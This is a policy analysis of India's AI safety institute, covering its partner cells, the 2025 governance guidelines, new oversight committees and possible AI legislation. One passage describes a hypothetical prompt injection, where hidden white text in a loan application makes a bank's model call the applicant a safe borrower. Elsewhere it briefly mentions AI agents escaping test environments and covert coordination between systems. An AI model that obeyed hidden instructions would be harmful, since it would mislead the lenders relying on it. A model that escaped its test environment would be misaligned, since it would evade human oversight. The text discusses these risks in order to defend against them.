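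Mohanty suggested that the government strengthen incentives by making adherence to voluntary AI frameworks a condition of public contracts and IndiaAI Mission funding. Companies could still refuse, but they would then be ineligible for both. This could work well with a company that wanted to sell its model to ministries. It would not influence one that sold only to the public, and the Hindi chatbot's original developer might have no business in India at all.

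Events in 2026 made the objection harder to dismiss. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) describes how Indians again debated binding oversight and independent testing after AI agents broke out of their test environments that summer. Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, called for independent checks and tiered rules on access to AI systems. Ravindran had chaired the expert subcommittee that in 2024 preferred to leave outside review to companies' voluntary commitments.

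## The institute as it was set up

On 30 January 2025 Ashwini Vaishnaw announced that India would have an AI safety institute. It would be part of the IndiaAI Mission, with a central hub and partner institutions. Official documents soon described it as established, but in October 2026 a senior Mission official still spoke of it as yet to be formally constituted.

### The launch and the partner cells

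According to IndiaAI, the institute was announced on the same day as more than 18,000 GPUs for researchers and start-ups, a call for proposals to build Indian foundation models, and funding for AI applications. NeGD's *Media Interaction on IndiaAI’s safe & secure indigenous AI model* (2025), a notice from the government's e-governance division, gives the institute's purpose as enabling researchers, developers and others to develop tools, frameworks and processes for AI safety. On this description, the institute would mainly help other people do safety work.

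Sahiba's design was the closest of those proposed in 2024 to the government's, which also had a hub and spokes under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. But Sahiba wanted the spokes to represent different groups, including civil society. In the government's version, universities and companies would join the hub to take on projects, which makes them more like contractors. The government did not adopt the Digital Empowerment Foundation's civil society quota or safety committees, and it kept only the reliance on universities from Chaudhuri's proposed international laboratory.

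In May 2025 IndiaAI invited organisations to become partners. The arrangement was to work as follows:

1. An organisation applies and lists the areas in which it could help. It must already have expertise in AI and the necessary infrastructure.
2. If IndiaAI selects it, it sets up a dedicated "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell".
3. The institute divides its work among the cells according to their expertise and what they offered to do.
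4. Each cell carries out its assigned work, which the institute can change as new needs arise.

Universities, research bodies, start-ups, companies, trusts and government agencies could apply. IndiaAI extended the deadline by a month, to 9 July 2025. Its list of important dates did not include a date for choosing the partners.

Cells are a cheap way to start because the institute can use existing laboratories and researchers. They could also cover more languages than one office in Delhi. A university in Assam could test chatbots in Assamese while one in Kerala tested them in Malayalam, using the same scoring method. But the hub would need its own skilled staff to write that method and check the results. It would also have to prevent a company's cell from testing its own or a competitor's products.

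Meanwhile, IndiaAI was choosing projects from the pillar's second call for proposals, which was separate from the search for partners. Press Information Bureau (2025) reported in October that a committee had selected five projects from more than 400 proposals. At least two of the five were on deepfake detection, including Saakshya, a project of IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras.

The number of proposals is encouraging for the institute. Doubters had questioned in 2024 whether India had the expertise, but hundreds of groups thought they could contribute. IndiaAI funded about one in eighty, so it had plenty of candidates for further work if it could find the money.

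### The principles and the map of institutions

On 5 November 2025 MeitY published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which set out where the institute would fit among India's other public bodies. Balaraman Ravindran, who had chaired the subcommittee behind the January report, also chaired the committee that had been drafting the guidelines since July. Its members included Abhishek Singh, who had led the 2024 consultation on the institute, and Amlan Mohanty, who had argued for an institute in the Carnegie India essay of June 2024.

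The committee adapted its seven principles, or "sutras", from the RBI committee's FREE-AI report:

1. Trust is the Foundation
2. People First
3. Innovation over Restraint
4. Fairness and Equity
5. Accountability
6. Understandable by Design
7. Safety, Resilience and Sustainability

Most of these resemble the eight principles in the January report, although privacy no longer has its own heading. The third, which is new, says that responsible innovation should take priority over caution, "all other things being equal". Early evidence about a new risk is usually incomplete, so officials who are unsure what to make of a worrying test result could use this principle as a reason to wait, even though other things are rarely equal.

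The committee divided the work of governing AI among seven kinds of body.

| Body | Main job |
|---|---|
| AI Governance Group (AIGG) | Set overall policy and coordinate it across the government |
| Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) | Advise the AIGG on new capabilities, risks, gaps in regulation and diplomacy |
| AI Safety Institute | Research and assess risks, draft standards, give technical advice |
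| MeitY | Lead on AI governance and promote the use of AI |
| Other ministries and agencies, such as home affairs, education and CERT-In | Make and enforce rules in their own fields |
| Sector regulators, such as the RBI, SEBI and TRAI | Make and enforce rules for their industries |
| Standards bodies: the Bureau of Indian Standards and TEC | Write standards and make testing procedures uniform |

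This is a sensible division of labour. The institute would draft standards and the standards bodies would complete them, so it would not have to compete with TEC. Organisations that already had enforcement powers would continue to handle enforcement. The committee also gave regulators the lead in monitoring harm in their own industries, which would leave the institute free to look at general-purpose models.

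### What the institute was supposed to do

The committee suggested ten functions for the institute:

- coordinate with agencies and regulators on AI safety
- analyse new risks and gaps in regulation
- draft guidelines, codes, standards and testing frameworks, together with regulators
- give practical advice on voluntary safety measures
- forecast the effects of AI, including on online safety, privacy, data governance, labour and competition
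- promote tools for reducing bias, testing fairness and explaining AI decisions
- form partnerships with companies to build tools, including some for law enforcement
- run training programmes
- represent India in international forums, including the network of safety institutes
- give the AIGG and the TPEC risk assessments, policy recommendations and updates on whether companies are complying

None of the ten items on the list is to test AI models. The committee did want testing, which appears in the paragraphs before the list and in the foreword by MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan. But a small institute could work through this list for years without examining a model. Training courses and draft codes are also easier to finish than tests and less likely to annoy a company or a minister.

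The list also fits poorly with the risks the committee identified. The committee named six main kinds, including loss of control over AI systems and threats to national security such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also warned that advanced systems might coordinate through covert protocols. This was a big change from the early policy papers, which hardly mentioned such risks. Yet the tools the committee asked the institute to promote are for bias, fairness and explanation, and the forecasting topics do not include cyberattacks or loss of control. The general instruction to analyse new risks would cover them if the institute's managers read it that way.

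Elsewhere in the guidelines, the committee suggested that bodies such as the institute explain how existing laws apply to AI. Companies needed this help in March 2024, when they could not tell whether MeitY's advisories were binding. But explaining the law is a job for lawyers, and a bank would still care more about how the RBI interprets its own rules.

Reporting on companies' compliance could cause more trouble. According to the argument in The Hindu in 2024, companies would share more with a body that could not punish them. The institute cannot punish anyone, but it would send updates to a government group responsible for holding companies to account. A company might then hesitate to show the institute a model's weaknesses. The institute could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance which findings it would pass on, for example only those about dangers to the public.

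### The governance group that the government formed

MeitY created the AIGG on 13 April 2026, five months after the guidelines came out, and renamed it the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, from an association of privacy professionals, calls it India's first formal, top-level body for coordinating AI policy across ministries. MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) lists ten members:

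- the Minister of Electronics and IT, Ashwini Vaishnaw, as chair
- the minister of state in the same ministry, Jitin Prasada, as vice-chair
- the secretary of MeitY, who convenes the group
- the Principal Scientific Adviser
- the Chief Economic Adviser
- the chief executive of NITI Aayog
- the secretaries of the departments of telecommunications, economic affairs, and science and technology
- a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat

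The group's membership had changed a good deal since the January 2025 report first proposed a coordination committee.

| | Proposed in January 2025 | Proposed in November 2025 | Formed in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Possibly the PSA | The PSA | The IT minister |
| Regulators and similar bodies | RBI, SEBI, TRAI, the insurance regulator, ICMR | TRAI, the Competition Commission, the Data Protection Board, and others such as the RBI and SEBI | None |
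| Standards bodies | Bureau of Indian Standards and TEC | None | None |
| People from outside government | Yes, to speak for developers, users and others | None | None |
| Technical support | A secretariat in MeitY | The TPEC and the institute | The TPEC |

Losing the regulators matters most because they were the members who could make joint guidance binding. Without them, the group can still send its guidance to the RBI or TRAI, but nobody from either will have heard the discussion or had a chance to say the plan would not work.

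One argument for the smaller group is that ten people can decide more easily than thirty. Another is that a minister can commit the government, which a scientific adviser cannot do. The secretaries for telecommunications and economic affairs also deal regularly with TRAI and the RBI. But the inter-ministerial group has no one from the health or home ministries, although hospitals and the police are among the most sensitive users of AI. The security council's inclusion is less surprising, since Mohanty and Sahu had expected it to have great influence.

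Six of the group's nine tasks come from the November guidelines. The other three are about jobs and the spread of AI. According to The Manufacturing Frontier's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*, they reflect the annual Economic Survey, in which the finance ministry had asked for an authority to align AI with the labour market. The group must plan for a decade of AI deployment, assess the effects on employment, and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer".

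That last task could have been the institute's best route to influence. A decision to deploy AI in rural clinics, for example, ought to depend partly on how often it makes dangerous mistakes. But MeitY told the group to judge readiness by the available data, skills, legal frameworks and capacity for labour adjustment. It did not list safety test results, which a one-line amendment to the order could add.

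The group is also under pressure to show results. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that officials expected the group to steer most funding towards a few uses in health care, agriculture and education, with measurable outcomes in 12 to 18 months. This gives its members a strong reason to ask for tools that can be used soon, and less reason to ask for tests that might delay them.

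### The expert committee

MeitY formed the TPEC on the same day as the AIGEG. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) names six members:

- the secretary of MeitY, as chair
- Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras
- Rajat Moona, the director of IIT Gandhinagar
- one representative each of NASSCOM, the Data Security Council of India (an industry body for data protection and cybersecurity) and MAIT, which represents hardware manufacturers

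News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) reports that the ministry described them as a carefully selected group from research, industry and digital policy. Half of them represent industry associations. The drafting committee had suggested experts in law, public administration and national security as well as engineering, but the order reserves no seat for a lawyer, a security official or anyone from civil society. Ravindran's membership at least provides continuity, since he led the work on both the January report and the November guidelines.

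The staff of the Technical Secretariat proposed in January 2025 could have collected information full time. The TPEC's members have other jobs, and two of them run or teach at large universities. They can assess papers given to them but are unlikely to write many themselves.

The drafting committee seems to have expected the institute to do that work, since it wanted the institute to have a "dedicated secretariat for research, drafting, and capacity building". This moved the secretariat proposed in January into the institute, so if the institute has no staff, nobody is doing the secretariat's job.

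Neither April order mentions the institute. MeitY asked the TPEC to identify "potential risks and regulatory gaps", which is almost exactly the task the institute already had under the guidelines. The overlap would be harmless if the institute found the risks and the TPEC decided which ones deserved the ministers' attention. But the orders do not require the TPEC to consult the institute or respond to anything the institute sends it.

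### How a new risk would reach a regulator

Suppose that researchers at one of the institute's cells discover a flaw in a popular foreign language model. When the model reads a document, it also obeys instructions hidden in the text. Several Indian banks use it to summarise loan applications, so an applicant could add a line in white letters on a white page telling the model to describe them as a safe borrower. Under the November guidelines and the April orders, the warning could travel like this:

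1. The cell reports the flaw to the hub, which repeats the test and writes a risk assessment.
2. The hub sends the assessment to the TPEC, which briefs the AIGEG.
3. The AIGEG discusses it and passes its advice to the RBI.
4. The RBI directs banks to screen documents for hidden text, or to have an employee read every application.
5. The institute drafts a standard test for hidden instructions, and the Bureau of Indian Standards or TEC turns it into a national standard.

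The warning could stall at any of these stages. The hub may have nobody free to repeat the test. The orders do not specify how often the TPEC or the AIGEG must meet, and the AIGEG's chair is also in charge of the railways and of information and broadcasting. The RBI would then receive advice about a test it did not see from a group it does not belong to, and could reasonably decide to start its own inquiry.

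The drafting committee also wanted the institute to give regulators technical guidance, so the hub could send its results directly to the RBI the same afternoon. It could also tell CERT-In, which can issue binding directions on cybersecurity. For a flaw in banking software, this would be much better than waiting for two committees, and the institute should probably treat it as the normal procedure.

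The long route matters for risks that no sector regulator is responsible for. For example, the same flaw could let a job applicant fool a company's hiring software, or let a website take control of someone's personal AI assistant. In such cases the institute would need the AIGEG to decide who should act. This would often be MeitY, whose powers over AI developers were already in doubt in 2024.

The institute would in turn learn about many problems from the national database of AI incidents, a proposal the drafting committee carried over from the January report. The committee scheduled only the groundwork for the short term and the working database for the medium term, and gave no dates for either. Until the database was running, the institute would depend on its own tests, newspaper stories and whatever regulators chose to share.

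If the flawed model is an Indian one that the Mission paid for, the institute's conflict of interest extends to every level of the official route. MeitY's secretary chairs the TPEC and convenes the AIGEG, and MeitY's minister chairs the AIGEG. The other ministries on the AIGEG could object, but only if they heard about the flaw.

### The institute's record

Official accounts of the institute's status conflict. IndiaAI wrote in its call for partners that the institute "has been established". In the November 2025 guidelines, Krishnan wrote that the Mission had "instituted" it, and the drafting committee called it "recently established". But on 7 October 2026, twenty months after the launch, the Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, told a Delhi conference that the Mission intended to fund more safety projects after the institute's formal constitution, Business Standard reports.

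These statements are compatible if the institute existed as a programme, with a mandate and a call for partners, but not yet as an organisation. Other evidence points the same way:

- **Leadership.** The guidelines list eleven people who worked on the draft in 2025, and none has a title at the institute. The closest is Kalika Bali, an adviser on Safe and Trusted AI at IndiaAI. This is weak evidence, since the institute could have appointed a director later, but a working institute would normally have had someone on a committee that was deciding its functions.
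- **Money.** The drafting committee recommended that the government give the institute "adequate resources", which suggests that it did not have them. The Mission had set aside only Rs 20.46 crore for all its safety work.
- **Projects.** Shrivastava said the pillar had thirteen projects. The first call had produced eight and the second five, so the total had not grown in the year since October 2025.
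- **Tests.** Mayank Vatsa, the IIT Jodhpur professor, said at the time of Shrivastava's remarks that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date". Benchmarks were part of the first item in the institute's mandate.

Vatsa's criticism deserves some weight because his own institution has received grants from the safety pillar, and he would gain little by belittling its work. His claim may be too sweeping, since it depends heavily on what counts as a safety benchmark, and some of the thirteen projects are building tools that could become one. But a specialist in the field would presumably have known if the institute had published a widely used test of its own.

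The guidelines did little to give the institute access to leading companies' models. They asked companies to publish reports on the risks of their systems, and to share reports containing sensitive information confidentially with "relevant regulators". Taken literally, this would give regulators such as the RBI details that the institute could not see, although the institute's staff would be better able to understand them. To encourage voluntary safety measures, the committee suggested offering companies access to sandboxes, official certificates and technical help. It did not make these rewards conditional on letting the institute test a model before release.

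The committee also wanted the institute to "anchor" India's participation in the international network of safety institutes, but this did not make India a member. India had not joined the Seoul statement in which other governments planned the network, and an institute without published tests would have little to offer its partners.

The institute may at least have access to good hardware. According to the guidelines, the government was building a secure cluster of 3,000 newer GPUs for "sovereign and strategic applications", in addition to the Mission's 38,000 subsidised ones. Such a cluster would suit tests of whether a model can plan a cyberattack on a power grid, because both the questions and the answers have to stay secret. The guidelines do not reserve any of the cluster for the institute.

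### Two meanings of "institute"

A week before Shrivastava spoke, the Hindustan Times published the opinion article arguing that India urgently needed its own AI safety institute. This would have puzzled a reader of the guidelines, because MeitY had for more than a year been describing the institute as established.

The two sides meant different things by "institute". In the guidelines' glossary, MeitY defines the institute as a body under the IndiaAI Mission that promotes safe AI innovation "by coordinating research and collaboration". The article's summary describes safety institutes as organisations that test AI models for risk and develop the science of measuring it. Thirteen projects at universities and companies, with an office at IndiaAI to manage the grants, could meet the first definition, but they meet the second only if someone also tests models and reports the results.

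The second definition is better. It fits the British institute, which began testing models within months. It also matches the reason for having a separate institute, since IndiaAI could already coordinate research before January 2025. It is also closer to what the drafting committee wanted, because the committee asked for testing in the text of the guidelines, though it left testing off the list of functions.

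The government can fairly reply that coordination has to come first when public money is short and most of the experts work at universities. That was a good reason for starting with grants in 2025. It is less convincing for late 2026, because by then the grants had not led to a formally constituted institute and the models had become much more capable. Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026), an August column, presented frontier AI as a risk to the operation of whole institutions and called for stronger Indian evaluation.

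Shrivastava himself saw a dire need for regulation and guardrails, citing Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. He also wanted India to help shape safety rules, after the American and Chinese presidents agreed in September to open a channel to discuss AI safety and incidents. Mohanty and Bharadwaj made much the same argument for an institute in 2024. India can ask for a place in such talks because of its size, but it would have more to contribute if its officials could bring their own test results.

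The lack of an institute may also be slowing policy at home. In October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. By early December it had not appeared, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). New models will keep arriving, so the ministry needs people who can examine them quickly and explain what has changed. It could get them without creating a large organisation. Singapore designated a university centre as its institute, and the ministry could do the same with one of its partners, provided that it also appointed a director, hired a few permanent testers and let them publish.

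## The institute and a future AI law

In April 2023 the Indian government told Parliament that it was not planning an AI law. In October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India needed one. MeitY has not published a draft or the consultation paper that was supposed to come first. A law would be the best chance so far to settle who pays for the safety institute and whether it can make a company hand over a model.

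### Two positions in the spring of 2023

In a written reply on 5 April 2023, Vaishnaw listed bias, privacy violations, opaque systems and unclear responsibility for harm as problems with AI. He then said that the government was not considering "bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence", Deccan Herald reported. Officials expected standards and good practice to deal with these problems.

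Yet on 9 March, four weeks earlier, MeitY's minister of state, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, had presented plans in Bengaluru for a Digital India Act to replace the IT Act. The ministry's slides, *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), described the IT Act as a product of the early internet, written before online shopping and social media. The Hindu reported that the government was also reconsidering safe harbour.

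The law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan lists quality testing frameworks, algorithmic accountability, and assessments of threats and vulnerabilities among the proposals for high-risk AI systems. Mandal and Rishikaa (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, describe the plan as a "legal, institutional quality testing framework". The plan came eight months before Britain opened its safety institute, and it is the closest the government has come to proposing a legal requirement to test AI.

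The idea went no further because the bill never appeared. On 23 May 2023, Chandrasekhar promised a first draft by the first week of June, according to Lokmat Times' *Digital India Act to curb high-risk AI, enable startup innovation* (2023). Two years later, Mandal and Rishikaa wrote that no draft had circulated. By November 2024, MeitY was instead considering an amendment to the IT Act, which Mohanty and Sahu expected to be quicker than a new Act.

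Udayavani's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023) called the government's change of position a U-turn, which is a little harsh. The April reply was about a law on AI, and the Digital India Act was a general internet law with some provisions on AI, so an official could have defended both. But a company planning its next product would still not have known what to expect.

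### Waiting for consensus

In July 2024 Vaishnaw told reporters at the Global IndiaAI Summit that a law would require political consensus. He said all sections of society first had to understand AI's dangers and potential, and "only then should we approach legal action" (Outlook Business, *Discussions Around AI Regulations Ongoing; Political Consensus Required*).

On 6 December Rajeev Shukla, a member of the upper house, asked whether the government was planning an AI law and, if not, why not. MeitY's reply, *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024), does not say whether a law is planned. It names hallucination, bias, misinformation and deepfakes as challenges, and lists the IT Rules, the data protection Act, the PSA's Advisory Group and a committee on deepfakes. The list does not include the safety institute, although MeitY had consulted on it two months earlier.

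Vaishnaw was more forthcoming in the lower house on 11 December, when he said the government was "open to the idea" of a law if the House agreed and society had reached a consensus, according to NDTV's *Government Open To New Law On AI Regulation*. He was mainly talking about fake narratives and who should be held responsible for them, rather than AI in general.

The minister was open to an AI law if there was consensus for it, but nobody had to define consensus. Mohanty and Sahu had just found broad agreement that India did not need a comprehensive law yet, so the minister could stay open to the idea indefinitely.

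### The institute as a substitute for a law

The committee behind the November 2025 guidelines concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage. The government repeated this to the upper house on 19 December 2025, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), and said it could rely on existing laws and industry-specific regulators. The harms it named included bias, discrimination, exclusion and limited transparency. Existing regulators handle such harms best because there is usually a particular bank or insurer to investigate.

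Vaishnaw also used the institute to argue against a law. At the launch of two NITI Aayog reports before the Delhi AI summit of February 2026, he said that many countries treated AI safety as a legal challenge and believed a law would ensure it. He said India had taken "a very different approach", with an institute that was a "virtual network" (Zee Business, *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*).

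He was right that a law alone does not make AI safe. Parliament could order every platform to detect deepfakes and achieve little if nobody had a detector that worked. But the institute cannot replace a law, because even if a university in the network builds an excellent detector, no platform has to use it.

### The turn of 2026

The government's position changed within a few months:

- In late April, officials expected the new AI Governance and Economic Group to push for a single legal framework. It would apply to every company offering AI tools in India, including developers of language models, Aryan reported.
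- In June, Vaishnaw told the news agency PTI that the IT law dated from well before modern AI and that India might need a new legal framework.
- On 3 July, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reports both remarks.
- On 9 July, Krishnan said the ministry would begin talks with interested groups and start drafting, according to IAPP.
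- On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. It would focus on safety, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026).
- On 23 October, at a conference in Delhi, he said that AI's risks now warranted a law. The paper would come in the coming weeks, but he gave no date.
- On 6 December, with the paper four weeks overdue, Hindustan Times reported that MeitY blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models.

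As in June 2023, a minister had named a publication date, but the paper had still not appeared at that point.

EconoTimes noted that Vaishnaw did not say in October what had changed his mind. Krishnan had been more forthcoming in July, when he said that existing law had coped with deepfakes so far but might not be enough for what came next. He also pointed out that the United States, once "the loudest voice against AI regulation", was now regulating access to certain frontier models, according to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026).

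The Reserve Bank was worried about the same models. In early June it gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of the gaps in their defences against cyber risks from frontier AI, IAPP reports. One of its deputy governors spoke publicly about models in the same class as Anthropic's Mythos. The timing is weak evidence that concern about hacking did more than concern about bias or deepfakes to change the government's mind, although Vaishnaw mostly talked about deepfakes in October.

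The reason given for the delay is only partly convincing. A paper that tied companies' duties to particular abilities could go out of date in a month. But Parliament could put the powers in the Act and leave the thresholds to rules, which a ministry can update without a new vote.

### What the law might contain

Officials have released few details. In *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी!*, a Hindi report for Business Standard, Ojha (2026) writes that the government may set a comprehensive risk framework that companies would have to follow when launching new AI services in India. The government is also examining whether AI companies should keep safe harbour, Outlook Business reports.

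It is still unclear whether chatbots have safe harbour. In the summer of 2026 Manish Tewari, a member of Parliament, asked whether they count as intermediaries. According to IAPP, the minister of state, Jitin Prasada, replied that it depends on the service, what the AI system does and which provisions apply. Lawyers had been arguing over the same question since March 2024.

Vaishnaw wants industry to take the main responsibility for tackling AI's risks. He also said the consultation paper would "form the basis for the regulations on AI", but that a law had to come with technical solutions (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). In the remarks that IANS and EconoTimes reported, he did not explain what the institute would do under such a law.

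A compulsory risk framework would need somebody to measure risk. If a company must show that its new model gives hackers little help, an official has to decide which tests count and whether the company ran them properly. MeitY had nobody to do this in March 2024, when it demanded that companies get permission before releasing unreliable models.

### Three legal forms

Parliament could make the institute an adviser, a testing body with a right of access to models, or a regulator.

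| | Adviser | Testing body | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers needed | None over companies | To require access to models and documents, with a penalty for refusal that a court or another agency imposes | To make rules, investigate, order changes and impose fines |
| Effect on sector regulators | They can use its advice or ignore it | They keep enforcement and get test results they could not obtain themselves | They share authority over AI in their industries, or lose it |
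| Support in India | MeitY's officials and most of the 2024 proposals | Some calls for independent testing, but no detailed proposal | Sridhar, and TRAI for an authority of its own design |
| Opposition | Sridhar | Probably the companies that oppose any AI law | MeitY's officials in 2024, and most of industry |

**An advisory institute** does not need a law but would benefit from one. Pattanaik (2026) argues in *From Guidelines to Law* that a single ministry makes India's AI rules without a vote in Parliament, so they are easy to issue and just as easy to reverse. His example is the permission requirement of March 2024. The institute has the same weakness, since a minister announced it and a later minister could drop it. An Act could give it its own budget, a director with a fixed term and a duty to publish its results. None of this would cost companies anything, so they would have little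 reason to object.

Mohanty and Sahu wanted the institute to provide independent expertise and leave enforcement to others. Sector regulators would take the lead in their own industries. For everything else, they suggested either giving MeitY more resources or creating a new regulator, separate from the institute, to enforce the IT Act and oversee AI.

Provisions for a testing body would need more careful drafting. The Act would have to specify which models it covers, whether testers can see them before release, and whether testers can demand a version without safeguards. It would also have to protect trade secrets. CERT-In is a partial precedent, since it can already demand information from companies under the IT Act.

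Interviewees in Mohanty and Sahu's paper named a lack of investigative powers as one reason the government could not enforce AI rules well. Mohanty and Sahu recommended letting the government require testing and audits if it had evidence of market failure. But much of this evidence would come from testing, so a right of access would have to come before proof of harm, at least for the most capable models.

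The right should also cover the government's own systems. Pattanaik describes a widow in Hyderabad who lost her family's subsidised rice because Telangana's welfare software confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. Officials believed the software, and thousands of other families also lost their rations. A small team of testers with access could have taken 500 households that the system had struck off and checked by hand, within a few weeks, how many owned a car. The check would not have required any company to admit fault, but the state government might have objected strongly.

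**A regulator** could act on its own findings, as Sridhar wanted. Like the authority TRAI proposed, it would overlap with the sector regulators unless the Act specified which regulator took precedence.

Combining the two jobs creates a less obvious problem, which is that regulators and researchers need different kinds of tests. A regulator that fines a company has to defend the decision in court, so it needs tests that stay the same for everyone and that the company can examine. Researchers looking for dangerous abilities need to change their tests constantly and keep the questions secret. An organisation that did both would probably come to favour the tests that are easiest to defend.

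### Would companies share less with a body that can compel them?

The December 2024 article in The Hindu argued that companies share more with a body that cannot punish them. But they can also refuse to share anything with such a body. Britain and the European Union have tried different arrangements, and their experience does not fully support either position.

Britain relied on the voluntary promises that companies had made at Bletchley. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not yet given the British institute access to their models before release. The institute published its first results that May, and all five models it covered were already available to the public. Access improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

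Voluntary access can work, but getting it took about a year and depended on which companies were willing to grant it. An Indian institute would be asking for the same access with much less to offer in return.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of fines did not stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from cooperating with the EU. All three signed its voluntary code of practice in 2025, most likely because signing was the simplest way to show that they complied with the Act. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

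This is decent evidence that the threat of fines does not end cooperation. It is weaker evidence about candour, because signing a code is much easier than reporting an embarrassing flaw that nobody else has found. The Act as passed in 2024 also delayed the AI Office's enforcement powers over these models until August 2026, so there are only a few months of experience to go on.

Compulsory testing could also lead a company to withhold its models from India if it found the requirements too heavy. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. If a company did the same in India, Indian users would lose the product, but a criminal abroad could still use it against an Indian bank.

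The law would resolve much of the disagreement if it separated the power to investigate from the power to punish. India already does this with air accidents. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau can demand evidence, and it aims to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame. A separate aviation regulator handles licences and penalties. NITI Aayog compared AI with aviation in 2018 but did not propose an investigator of this kind.

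An AI testing body could work in much the same way. It would have the right to examine a company's model, so the company could not refuse to take part, and it would have to warn CERT-In or the RBI if it found a serious danger. The Act could also bar regulators from fining a company for a flaw it had reported voluntarily and was fixing, which would give companies a reason to report flaws early.

The hardest case is a foreign developer with no office in India. If it ignored a demand for access, the government could do little except block the service. The developer might not be free to comply, since the United States now controls access to some frontier models. India would probably have to negotiate joint tests with the American or British institute. On 23 October, Vaishnaw suggested that the leading AI countries agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. This could help, provided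 that India has testers to send.

The institute can hire the staff it needs before Parliament passes an AI law, which may take years. Parliament passed the data protection Act in August 2023, and according to IAPP, companies were still preparing for its rules on children's data three years later. If the AI law takes as long, an institute that waits for its legal powers before recruiting will have no staff to use its first right of access when it receives it around 2030.
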